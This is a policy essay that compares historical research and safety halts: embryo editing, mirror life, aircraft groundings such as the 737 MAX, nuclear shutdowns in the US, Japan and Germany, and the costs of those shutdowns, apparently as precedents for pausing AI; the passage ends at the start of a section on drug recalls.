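In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited with CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of changing DNA. The edits were meant to make the girls resistant to HIV. Any changes would also pass to their children, which is why scientists had urged restraint. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had called it irresponsible to create such babies before researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed. They didn't call for an outright ban or name anyone to decide when these conditions were met, so a researcher could argue that they already had been.

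Several American scientists knew of the plan beforehand, and some objected privately, but none warned the public. Chinese investigators later found that the project had used privately raised money and evaded supervision. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Earlier that year, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, had called for a global moratorium on heritable editing.

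Like genetic engineering in 1974, human embryo editing had respected leaders who mostly agreed, and researchers had little to gain financially by breaking ranks. But one person with a fertility clinic, some skilled staff and modest funds could do the work without asking a public agency for anything. The Shenzhen team wanted publicity, so the prospect of peer disapproval should have deterred it, but its leader seems to have expected admiration. The condemnation and the prison sentence may well have deterred others, but they came after the edited twins were born.

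### Mirror-image bacteria

The most recent halt concerns mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but living things build their DNA and proteins from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. According to the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could infect a wide range of animals and plants and spread through the environment like an invasive species.

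According to *Alerte à la biologie miroir* in CNRS Le journal, 38 scientists warned in December 2024 of the danger of mirror organisms and argued that nobody should build them. ZME Science reported that Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell, had already stopped. Her decision gave the warning some of the authority that Boyer and Cohen's signatures had given the Berg letter.

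Official bodies have moved more slowly. Participants at a 2025 conference named after Asilomar signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the main British public funder only added mirror life to its guidance on research open to misuse, and that the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that major funders had not immediately imposed a moratorium. The US government went further. A footnote in its July 2026 policy lists the creation of mirror organisms among the research that federal agencies may not fund.

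The restraint on mirror life seems to be holding. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found no known active projects to build a mirror organism, although European, American and Chinese funders had paid for related work. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror life, which was still hypothetical in November. Restraint has been fairly easy so far, however, because scientists are giving up very little for now. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away and offered few benefits.

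Individual mirror molecules are a harder case, because they could make useful medicines. The WHO points out that research meant to produce helpful mirror enzymes could also bring mirror pathogens closer. Some immunologists also question how severe the threat is. According to AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, one of them, Dr Perrin, thought the warning had paid too little attention to the immune system's ability to respond and to the drugs that might work. If scientists keep disagreeing about the danger, they will probably struggle to agree on which steps towards a mirror cell to forbid.

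### Why some of these halts held

The 1974 and 2012 moratoria probably held mainly because so few laboratories did the work. A few dozen people could stop nearly all of it worldwide by agreeing among themselves, and each could find out roughly what the others were doing. By 2018, gene editing had spread much further. Peer pressure restrained almost everyone, but this was not enough because the field wanted to prevent even a single gene-edited birth.

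Shared funders helped moratoria work, though less than their power over grants would suggest. NIH could stop a project with a letter, but it relied on its own staff and grant holders to tell it which projects to stop, and many of them thought the research was valuable. It had no such power over companies or foreign laboratories that used their own money. When a government doesn't control the funding, it can ask for cooperation or pass a law. The US National Security Agency reportedly asked two AI companies to pause cryptography research in December 2026. Congress has never passed a general law on dangerous biological research.

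The importance of low commercial stakes is harder to judge, because they were low in every case where a halt held. The biotechnology industry barely existed during the Berg moratorium. Boyer helped found Genentech, one of its first companies, in April 1976, more than a year after Asilomar and two months before NIH issued its guidelines. Companies generally followed those guidelines voluntarily, but by then the rules allowed most of the work they wanted to do. Nobody knows whether Boyer and the other signatories would have stopped so readily if they had already had investors and close competitors.

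## Grounding aircraft fleets since 1979

Aviation regulators have standing legal power to order airlines to stop flying a type of aircraft, whereas the biologists of 1974 had to persuade each other to stop. Regulators have grounded whole fleets several times since 1979, usually within days. The best-known case is Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019, which much of the world grounded while the American regulator hesitated.

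### How a regulator grounds an aircraft

A new airliner model needs a type certificate, which is a regulator's approval of the design. Boeing gets its certificates from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Airbus from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate from the country that registers it.

When a fault turns up later, the regulator issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding rule that can require an inspection, a repair, a new procedure for pilots or an end to flying. Under the American regulation, eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the agency normally publishes a proposal and invites comments first, but can skip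 this step if the danger is imminent. It then sends an emergency directive straight to the known owners and operators, which binds each of them on receipt.

The FAA can also issue an emergency order, which takes effect at once. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court, but the aircraft stay grounded in the meantime unless a court intervenes.

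One regulator's finding usually spreads quickly to other countries. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates, and the authority that approved a design warns the others about its faults. Most other authorities lack its engineering data, so they generally adopt its directives, in some countries automatically. But every country keeps the power to ground aircraft on its own register.

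### The DC-10 and the 787

On 25 May 1979, the left engine of an American Airlines DC-10 and the pylon holding it to the wing tore off during take-off from Chicago. The crash killed 273 people. The FAA ordered inspections and let aircraft that passed them fly again. An airline passengers' association sued, and on 5 June a federal judge ordered the FAA to ground the DC-10. The next day, after inspectors found more cracks, the FAA suspended the aircraft's type certificate. Investigators traced the damage to a shortcut mechanics had taken, using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon in one piece.

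In 1979, European regulators let their airlines' DC-10s fly again weeks before the FAA lifted its own grounding, but the FAA kept those aircraft out of American airspace. A US appeals court ruled in 1981 that this ban had broken the Chicago Convention. Regulators were disagreeing about groundings long before the Boeing 737 MAX, though in 1979 the FAA was more cautious than its European counterparts.

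The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after lithium-ion batteries failed on two aircraft in nine days, though nobody died. Flights resumed that April, but accident investigators did not finish their report on the first fire until November 2014. The FAA could end the grounding without knowing the exact cause because Boeing had enclosed the battery in a steel box vented to the outside, so that a fire could not spread. An FAA engineer had proposed such a box before the fires, according to testimony in a Senate Commerce Committee report.

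### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as an update of a 1960s design. Its larger, heavier engines changed how it behaved close to a stall, in which the nose points too steeply for the wings to produce enough lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

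The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of the nose against the airflow, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could cause it to force the nose down in normal flight. According to the FAA (2020), if a pilot corrected the stabiliser with a switch and then let go, MCAS reset itself and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

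On 28 October 2018 this began to happen on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

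Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself. The agency removed the name MCAS from its draft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing was already working on new software, and in late November one of its officials told an American pilots' union that the work would take "maybe six weeks-ish".

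### The risk estimate of December 2018

On 3 December FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the MAX fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year lifetime, or about one every two years, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes.

Rough arithmetic makes this decision easier to understand. The estimate of 15 crashes in 30 years assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, which works out to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The FAA expected the new software by July 2019. About 300 aircraft would fly only some 200 aircraft-years before then, which implies about a 2% chance of another crash. Grounding the fleet for seven months to avoid a 2% risk may have seemed excessive.

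But the estimate assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance allowed four seconds. Boeing could find no record of telling the FAA. If one pilot in ten failed to react properly, the chance of a crash before July would have been roughly 20%. A National Academy of Sciences review later found gaps in the FAA's method and made 13 recommendations, according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

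It is unclear who in the FAA's leadership saw the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, told the committee's staff that he was unfamiliar with the details. In February 2019, Bahrami and colleagues briefed the committee's leaders and described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off".

### Three days in March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the next day. By 12 March, Australia, Singapore, Britain, France and Germany had done the same. Europe's ban, EASA's *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019), took effect that day at 3 p.m. Washington time. EASA wrote "None" in the field for the foreign directive on which its own was based.

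Three hours later the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, announced that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other regulator had supplied data that would justify a grounding. Canada then grounded its fleet too (Axios, *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*, 2019). The American order came at 3 p.m. on 13 March, 24 hours after Europe's and about 85 hours after the crash. President Trump announced it (Reints, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*, 2019).

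The FAA attributes the change to new evidence. That morning Boeing called Bahrami and showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. Wreckage from Ethiopia also indicated that the wing flaps had been up, and MCAS operates only when the flaps are up. Bahrami went straight to Elwell's office and advised grounding the fleet. Boeing said it had recommended the grounding, according to Business Jet Traveler, but in Bahrami's account Boeing's staff presented the data and asked what the FAA would do.

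The Transportation Department's inspector general found that individual FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the MAX sooner, while the investigation continued. One made a preliminary estimate that the risk was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow, which an official took to mean a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, according to an Associated Press story in the NZ Herald. At that rate, the chance of an accident during a three-day wait was only about 1.4%. The FAA's more serious mistake was to let the MAX fly for the four months between the crashes.

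The inspector general concluded that waiting for detailed data was normal FAA practice but called the process outdated, according to CNN (2023). HSToday's summary lists a recommendation that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet. The FAA therefore had only part of a standby halt, because the law settled who could ground the MAX and how, but nobody had specified in advance what would trigger a grounding.

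### Twenty months on the ground

The FAA's short order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing but barred them from taking off again. Airlines could get permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair, and Boeing could make test flights. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its licence to operate. The order would last until the FAA decided the emergency was over, and it contained no more specific criteria for lifting it.

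The FAA and Boeing worked out the changes while the 737 MAX fleet was grounded. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose is too high, and always leaves the pilots enough control to counter it. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots had to complete new training. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its airline had to install the software, separate some wiring, test both sensors and make a flight without passengers. Boeing and the FAA found several of the faults, including the wiring problem, which had nothing to do with either crash, only because they were re-examining the whole aircraft.

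This took far longer than the six weeks Boeing had predicted. FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. The order banned flying but not manufacture, so Boeing kept building the MAX and had about 400 in storage by December 2019. It stopped production from January to May 2020 and eventually compensated airlines for part of their losses.

The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020 and replaced it with a directive setting the conditions for return, according to its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). Passenger flights resumed in Brazil and the United States that December. Canada and the European Union followed in January 2021 after their own reviews, and both added a procedure that let pilots silence a distracting false stall warning. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. The regulators that had grounded the aircraft without waiting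 for the FAA were no longer willing to rely on the FAA's judgment that it was safe.

### Groundings since the MAX

Regulators have acted on three other airliner faults since then. The table sets them beside the earlier cases.

| Aircraft | Time from event to order | Aircraft affected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | 12 days | 138 in the US | Flying again after 37 days |
| 787, 2013 | 9 days after the first battery fire | 50 worldwide | Flying again after about three months |
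| 737 MAX, 2019 | 135 days after the first crash, 3½ after the second | 387 worldwide | Flying again in the US after 20 months |
| 737-9, 2024 | Less than a day | 171 under the US order | Flying again after about three weeks |
| MD-11, 2025 | 4 days | About 50 at UPS and FedEx | FedEx flying again by June 2026; UPS retired its fleet |
| A320 family, 2025 | 29 days | About 6,000 worldwide | Nearly all corrected within three days |

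On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a version of the MAX, lost a door plug soon after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an unused emergency exit. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 737-9s with such plugs the next day, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). Investigators found that the panel had left Boeing's factory without the bolts meant to hold it in place. Mechanics could check for missing bolts, so the condition for lifting the grounding was simple, and the FAA approved an inspection procedure on 24 January.

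The same day, the FAA told Boeing that it could not increase production of any MAX model. This limit lasted much longer than the grounding, and the FAA did not let Boeing go from 38 to 42 aircraft a month until October 2025. The FAA had grounded the aircraft quickly, but DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories, which is meant to prevent such faults, was not effective.

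On 4 November 2025 the left engine and pylon came off a UPS MD-11, a cargo aircraft descended from the DC-10, as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The accident closely resembled the one in 1979. *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026) reports that the crash killed the three people on board and twelve on the ground, and that investigators traced it to a broken bearing. UPS and FedEx stopped flying the type on 7 November on the advice of Boeing, which had taken over the original manufacturer. The FAA made the grounding compulsory the next day and soon extended it to the few remaining DC-10s.

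In 2011 Boeing told operators about earlier failures of the same part but judged that they did not endanger the aircraft. UPS never required the detailed inspections that could have found the problem, according to the Associated Press's *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026). The company blamed Boeing's guidance (Betz, *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections*, 2026). FedEx returned its MD-11s to service but plans to retire them by 2032 (Reuters, *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement*, 2026).

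The A320 correction affected far more aircraft than the MAX grounding and caused much less disruption. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots, injuring several passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software. On 28 November it told airlines to fix the problem before the next passenger flight, and EASA made this compulsory the same day. Most aircraft only needed the previous software reinstalled, which took two or three hours, but some older ones needed new hardware. Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix by 1 December. The halt was brief because airlines could return to a safe earlier version of the software, whereas every version of the MAX had included MCAS.

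### Whether trust makes groundings fast

Aviation halts may happen quickly because regulators know who operates every airliner, and an airline that ignores an order can lose its whole business. Passengers would also avoid an aircraft they had heard was unsafe. This explanation is simpler than the common one, which is that airlines trust the regulator to have good reasons and regulators trust each other. The common explanation also fits what happens after an order. Thousands of A320s went through the correction over one weekend, and airlines rarely fight groundings in court.

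The FAA was slower to order the MAX grounded because it trusted Boeing. It had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. In a 2016 survey, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from others at Boeing. A 2021 audit by the DOT OIG found that they were not independent enough and that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS. When the committee's staff asked Bahrami whether the discoveries after the Lion Air crash, such as the use of a single sensor, had raised serious concerns, he said no, because the design relied on pilots to intervene.

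The report by the House committee's Democratic staff calls this regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. Before the plane returned to service, the FAA checked the MCAS changes itself instead of delegating the work. Even then, according to a separate Senate Commerce Committee inquiry, Boeing improperly influenced the simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

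Regulatory capture can't be the whole explanation, because the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 within a day in 2024. The evidence was much easier to interpret then, because there was a hole in the side of an aircraft. In March 2019, the FAA had to decide whether two crashes shared a cause before it had the second aircraft's flight recorder data. Foreign regulators had no better data, but they were willing to act on the resemblance between the crashes. Acting was also easier for them, because none of them had led the original certification of the MAX or had Boeing as a national champion. In 2024, the FAA probably also wanted to avoid being last again.

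Manufacturers usually agreed to these halts before the regulator acted. Airbus recommended grounding the A320, Boeing recommended grounding the MD-11, and Boeing says it also recommended grounding the MAX. These cases are therefore poor evidence of how quickly a regulator would ground its own country's aircraft if the manufacturer objected. McDonnell Douglas did object to grounding the DC-10 in 1979, and the FAA suspended the aircraft's certificate only after a judge ordered it to ground the fleet.

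## Reactor shutdowns and licensing freezes after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Nuclear halts have often lasted longer than planned. The DC-10 airliner was flying again 37 days after its grounding in June 1979. That July, the American nuclear regulator ordered the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to stay shut, and it did not run again for more than six years. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, all of Japan's reactors were offline within 14 months, although nobody had ordered a national shutdown. Germany began with a three-month pause and eventually closed its whole nuclear industry. Other power stations had to replace the lost electricity, and economists have estimated how many people died as a result.

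### Three Mile Island and its sister reactors

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Very little radioactivity got out. But officials contradicted each other about the danger, and about 144,000 people left the area over five days, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

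Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the Three Mile Island reactor, had supplied seven similar ones to other plants. Their steam generators held relatively little water, which gave operators less time to react if the supply failed. Within about a month of the accident, the owners agreed to keep these reactors shut while they changed equipment, procedures and training, and the NRC made the agreements binding in May. Most of the seven had permission to restart by early July. This halt was short because the NRC knew what had gone wrong and could give each owner a list of changes to make.

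Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, made by the same manufacturer as the damaged Unit 2, was already shut down for refuelling when the accident happened. On 2 July 1979 the NRC ordered it to stay shut until there were assurances that it could run safely, according to *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, compiled by the local campaign group TMIA. Pennsylvania's governor had just written to oppose any restart until "a number of very serious issues" had been resolved. The NRC then set up a board to hold hearings. While these continued, operators cheated in their licence examinations, and in 1984 the company that had run the plant became the first American nuclear utility with a criminal conviction under the Atomic Energy Act, for falsifying leak tests at Unit 2. The NRC did not authorise a restart until 1985. By then the dispute was as much about the company's honesty as about the reactor, so repairs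 alone could not settle it.

### The licensing pause

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences. An American utility needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so companies with nearly finished plants had to wait. The NRC set no end date. Before licensing could resume, its staff had to work out which lessons from the accident should become requirements.

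The resulting Action Plan called for stricter training and testing of operators, reviews of control rooms, and more attention to small faults that could grow into large ones. The NRC also decided to station at least two inspectors at every plant. It allowed fuel loading and low-power tests again from February 1980 and issued the first new full-power licence that August, to North Anna 2 in Virginia. Over the next nine years it licensed more than 40 other reactors.

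About 70 reactors already had full-power licences, and most of them kept running while their owners made the changes. An NRC report to Congress in 1980 described the plan's short-term requirements as applying both to these reactors and to applicants close to getting a licence. The freeze therefore fell on new reactors, although the old ones more obviously needed improvement. This was politically much easier because no customers lost electricity they were already getting. Many advocates of pacing AI draw the same line between new models and existing ones.

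A new emergency-planning requirement let state governments hold up a plant long after the freeze had ended. Utilities had to plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles, with help from state and local officials whom the NRC could not compel to take part. New York refused to cooperate over the finished Shoreham plant on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed, in return for concessions from the state, never to operate it. Massachusetts also refused to cooperate over Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire, but in 1988 the NRC adopted a rule that let it rely on the utility's own plan. Seabrook got its licence in 1990, 17 years after its owners had applied to build it.

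### Orders had already collapsed

The figures in the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* don't fit well with the claim that regulators halted American nuclear power after one accident. People who think governments could stop AI for decades sometimes cite this supposed halt as a precedent.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Full-power licences issued |
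|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–74 | 129 | 16 | 38 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 17 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 | 10 |
| 1983–86 | 0 | 16 | 23 |
| 1987–90 | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Reactor orders fell by 90% in the four years before the Three Mile Island accident. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly since the 1973 oil crisis, and reactors were taking longer to build and costing more. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, an industry account, also attributes the lack of construction starts between 1977 and 2013 largely to cheaper gas and earlier building delays. Regulation caused some of those delays, but much of that regulation dated from before 1979.

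The accident probably still did the industry some harm. Cancellations rose from 37 to 48, though high interest rates and a recession contributed, and a survey after the accident found for the first time that more people opposed new reactors than supported them. Orders couldn't fall below zero, so we can't tell from them whether utilities would have started buying again in the 1980s without Three Mile Island. The number of reactors with full-power licences rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. The industry had already lost most of its customers before the freeze, which delayed a few plants by about a year.

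Some later shutdowns of single plants lasted much longer. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut its five working reactors under pressure from the NRC. Two restarted in 1988, one in 1991 and one in 1995. The fifth, Browns Ferry 1, stayed off until 2007. It kept its licence while it was shut, so it remained "operable" in the official statistics.

### How Japan's reactors stopped

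On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. About 160,000 people fled. Japan had 54 reactors, 37 of which had been running.

The national government intervened directly against only one other plant, Hamaoka, which stands in an area where seismologists expected a major earthquake. In May the prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked its owner to shut it down. Kan had no legal power to order a shutdown, but the company agreed within days.

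The remaining reactors stopped through routine maintenance. Japanese law required each one to shut for inspection roughly every 13 months. By custom, and under safety agreements with local authorities, utilities restarted reactors only with the governor's permission, though the law didn't require it. After Fukushima, most local leaders refused permission, so reactors went offline one after another and stayed off. The last stopped on 5 May 2012.

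In early July 2011 the mayor of Genkai, in south-western Japan, accepted the national government's safety assurances and agreed to let two reactors restart. Days later the government announced stress tests for all reactors, to calculate how large an earthquake or tsunami each could survive. The mayor felt betrayed and withdrew consent. Officials had hoped the tests would reassure people, but announcing them after declaring Genkai safe cast doubt on the officials' own judgement.

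Two reactors at Ohi did pass the tests, and the government let them run from July 2012 until September 2013 because it feared summer blackouts around Osaka. By then parliament had replaced the old regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. Its new standards took effect in July 2013 and applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. They required stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, more backup power and defences against terrorism. The first reactor to meet them, Sendai 1, restarted in August 2015.

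Meeting the standards did not guarantee that a reactor could run, because the regulator, a governor or a judge could each keep it off and none of them could turn it on alone. In March 2016 a district court ordered the owner of Takahama 3 to shut it down, although the new regulator had approved it, and a higher court took a year to reverse the decision.

Of the plants that have restarted, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest by capacity, took the longest. It belongs to TEPCO, which also ran Fukushima Daiichi. The regulator approved two of its reactors in 2017, then barred TEPCO from operating the plant from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures. The governor consented in late 2025. Unit 6 restarted in January 2026, according to PINA's *Japan restarts nuclear power plant almost 15 years since Fukushima disaster* (2026).

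That brought the number of restarted reactors to 15 (*Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026*, 2026). Owners have permanently retired 21 of the original 54, including all those at Fukushima, and the other 18 have not restarted. By September, delays and a data scandal had stalled the government's plans for more nuclear power (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Atomkraftpläne geraten nach neuen Problemen ins Stocken*). In November, TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after finding a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*). A lack of storage for spent fuel could cause the next shutdowns. The pools at three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will be full in five years, according to Yamaguchi (2026) in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive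 waste plans*.

Inspections at Genkai are routine again. Reactor 3 stopped for one on 30 June 2026 and restarted on 27 October, according to Fukuoka Now's *Genkai reactor 3 restarts after inspection*. An inspection of the same reactor that began in December 2010 lasted until March 2018.

### Germany's three-month moratorium

In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years, weakening a phase-out that an earlier government had made law in 2002. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The next day the federal government and the states with nuclear plants agreed to shut the seven oldest reactors for the same three months while experts reviewed the safety of all 17. An eighth reactor, already out of service for technical reasons, stayed off.

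Nothing had gone wrong at the German reactors, and they were not exposed to the kind of tsunami that hit Fukushima. The government justified the shutdowns with a clause in the Atomic Energy Act that lets regulators temporarily stop a plant that breaches its licence or endangers people. The state of Hesse used the clause to shut the utility RWE's two reactors at Biblis. RWE complied and then sued. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled the orders unlawful because the state had not given RWE a hearing or shown that the clause's conditions were met. The Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand that December.

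RWE's victory came too late to restart Biblis. In May 2011 the federal government's reactor safety experts had reported that German plants were generally better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, while a separate ethics commission recommended phasing out nuclear power within a decade. In June, parliament voted by a large majority to close the eight idle reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of a gas shortage. RWE could hope only for money, and the wider dispute over compensating the utilities lasted until 2021.

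Roosevelt's bank holiday had also stood on doubtful legal ground, but Congress approved it retroactively within days. The German parliament changed the law only for the future, which left the March orders open to legal challenge. The moratorium failed in court, yet most Germans and nearly all their politicians accepted the nuclear phase-out that followed. For the companies, the moratorium's weak point was that nobody had specified what a reactor must demonstrate in order to restart. The plants closed even though the review found no general reason to close them.

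### Deaths from dearer electricity in Japan

Japan replaced most of its lost nuclear power with imported coal, gas and oil, which made electricity more expensive. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) asked whether people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes. They compared 21 large cities, home to 28% of Japan's population, from 2007 to 2014.

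Their method depends on electricity prices having risen by different amounts in different regions. Each region had a single power company, and some companies had relied on nuclear power far more than others. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household prices rose by 38% around Tokyo but by only 15% in Chugoku, in the west, which had used little nuclear power. A household can't change its region's mix of power stations, so these differences work somewhat like an experiment.

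The study has three steps:

1. A 10% rise in price reduced household electricity use by about 3% two months later, after people had seen their bills. The response was clearer in winter than in summer.
2. Each additional hour below freezing raised the death rate by 0.028%, compared with an hour at 15–19°C.
3. Freezing hours killed more people when electricity was dearer. A 10% higher price added about 0.01 percentage points to the effect of each such hour.

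Based on these results, the study attributes about 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities to higher prices, or 1,280 over four years. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the national total would be more than 4,500. For comparison, the study cites a projection of 130 eventual deaths from Fukushima's radiation and a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

The claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident is less secure than it looks, because it rests on extrapolating from the cities to the rest of Japan. The 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from radiation and evacuation together. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) made the claim in its abstract. The 2022 revision drops it from the abstract but keeps it in the text.

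The size of the effect is also open to doubt. Oil passed $100 a barrel in 2012, partly because of instability in the Middle East, so some of the price increase would have happened with every reactor running. The tsunami had also wrecked several reactors, which no policy could have brought back. Temperatures are below freezing for 23% of hours in the Hokkaido region but 0.5% in Tokyo's, and many northern homes burn kerosene. The main result held when Neidell and colleagues excluded the northern regions, which partly answers this objection. On the other hand, they did not count deaths from the smoke of the additional coal and oil.

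A more basic objection is that the shutdown could only lower the risk of another accident, not prevent the one that had already happened. If it caused roughly 1,100 deaths a year, as the national estimate suggests, it would have saved lives overall only if the idle reactors would otherwise have caused an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every fifteen months, or one ten times as deadly every twelve years. Both seem very unlikely, even under the old safety standards. This calculation leaves out the people driven from their homes and the land they lost, which were the larger part of Fukushima's harm. But a narrower halt, covering the plants most exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis, could probably have removed much of the risk while causing far fewer deaths. The government could also have subsidised winter heating.

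### The cost of coal in Germany

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists estimated that the phase-out cost society €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from burning fossil fuels. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

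In their 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues had estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, with over 70% of it from deaths. That version attributed 1,100 additional deaths a year to the policy, as quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). These figures imply a value of nearly $8 million for each life lost. The estimate fell sharply between the two versions, which suggests that the total depends heavily on the modelling, but even the lowest figure is substantial.

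The model's baseline is the easiest part to dispute. Under the 2002 law, several of the oldest reactors would have closed within a few years anyway, so the 2011 decision only made them close sooner. Supporters of the phase-out also argue that it encouraged investment in wind and solar power, which would eventually reduce pollution. Comparing outcomes with and without the reactors misses this effect if that investment is held constant. People may also reasonably pay extra to avoid a small chance of having to abandon a city, but the additional smoke still harmed those who breathed it in the meantime.

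Germany's nuclear phase-out, which was meant to protect the public, also raised electricity prices, hurting consumers but increasing the profits of most power producers, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. Owners of coal plants were among those who gained.

The Tennessee Valley shutdowns had a similar effect in the 1980s. The economist Edson Severnini found that coal plants replaced the lost power and that babies born in the most polluted places weighed less.

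Nobody can identify the individual victims in any of these studies. Japanese authorities assess deaths from the evacuation individually so that families can claim condolence money, and newspapers report the running total. But someone who turned down the heating in Sapporo and died of a heart attack that winter is recorded only as a heart attack death. A minister who restarts a reactor can expect blame for any accident there, but is unlikely to be blamed for that death if the reactor stays shut.

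## Drug recalls and vaccine pauses since 1982

A drug with a hidden fault injures some patients, but halting it leaves others untreated. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial with a telephone call. Once a drug is on sale, the agency often has to ask the manufacturer to recall it, because it cannot order a recall of most drugs.

### What the FDA can order

| Type of halt | What stops | Order or request |
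|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold | A planned or current trial | Order |
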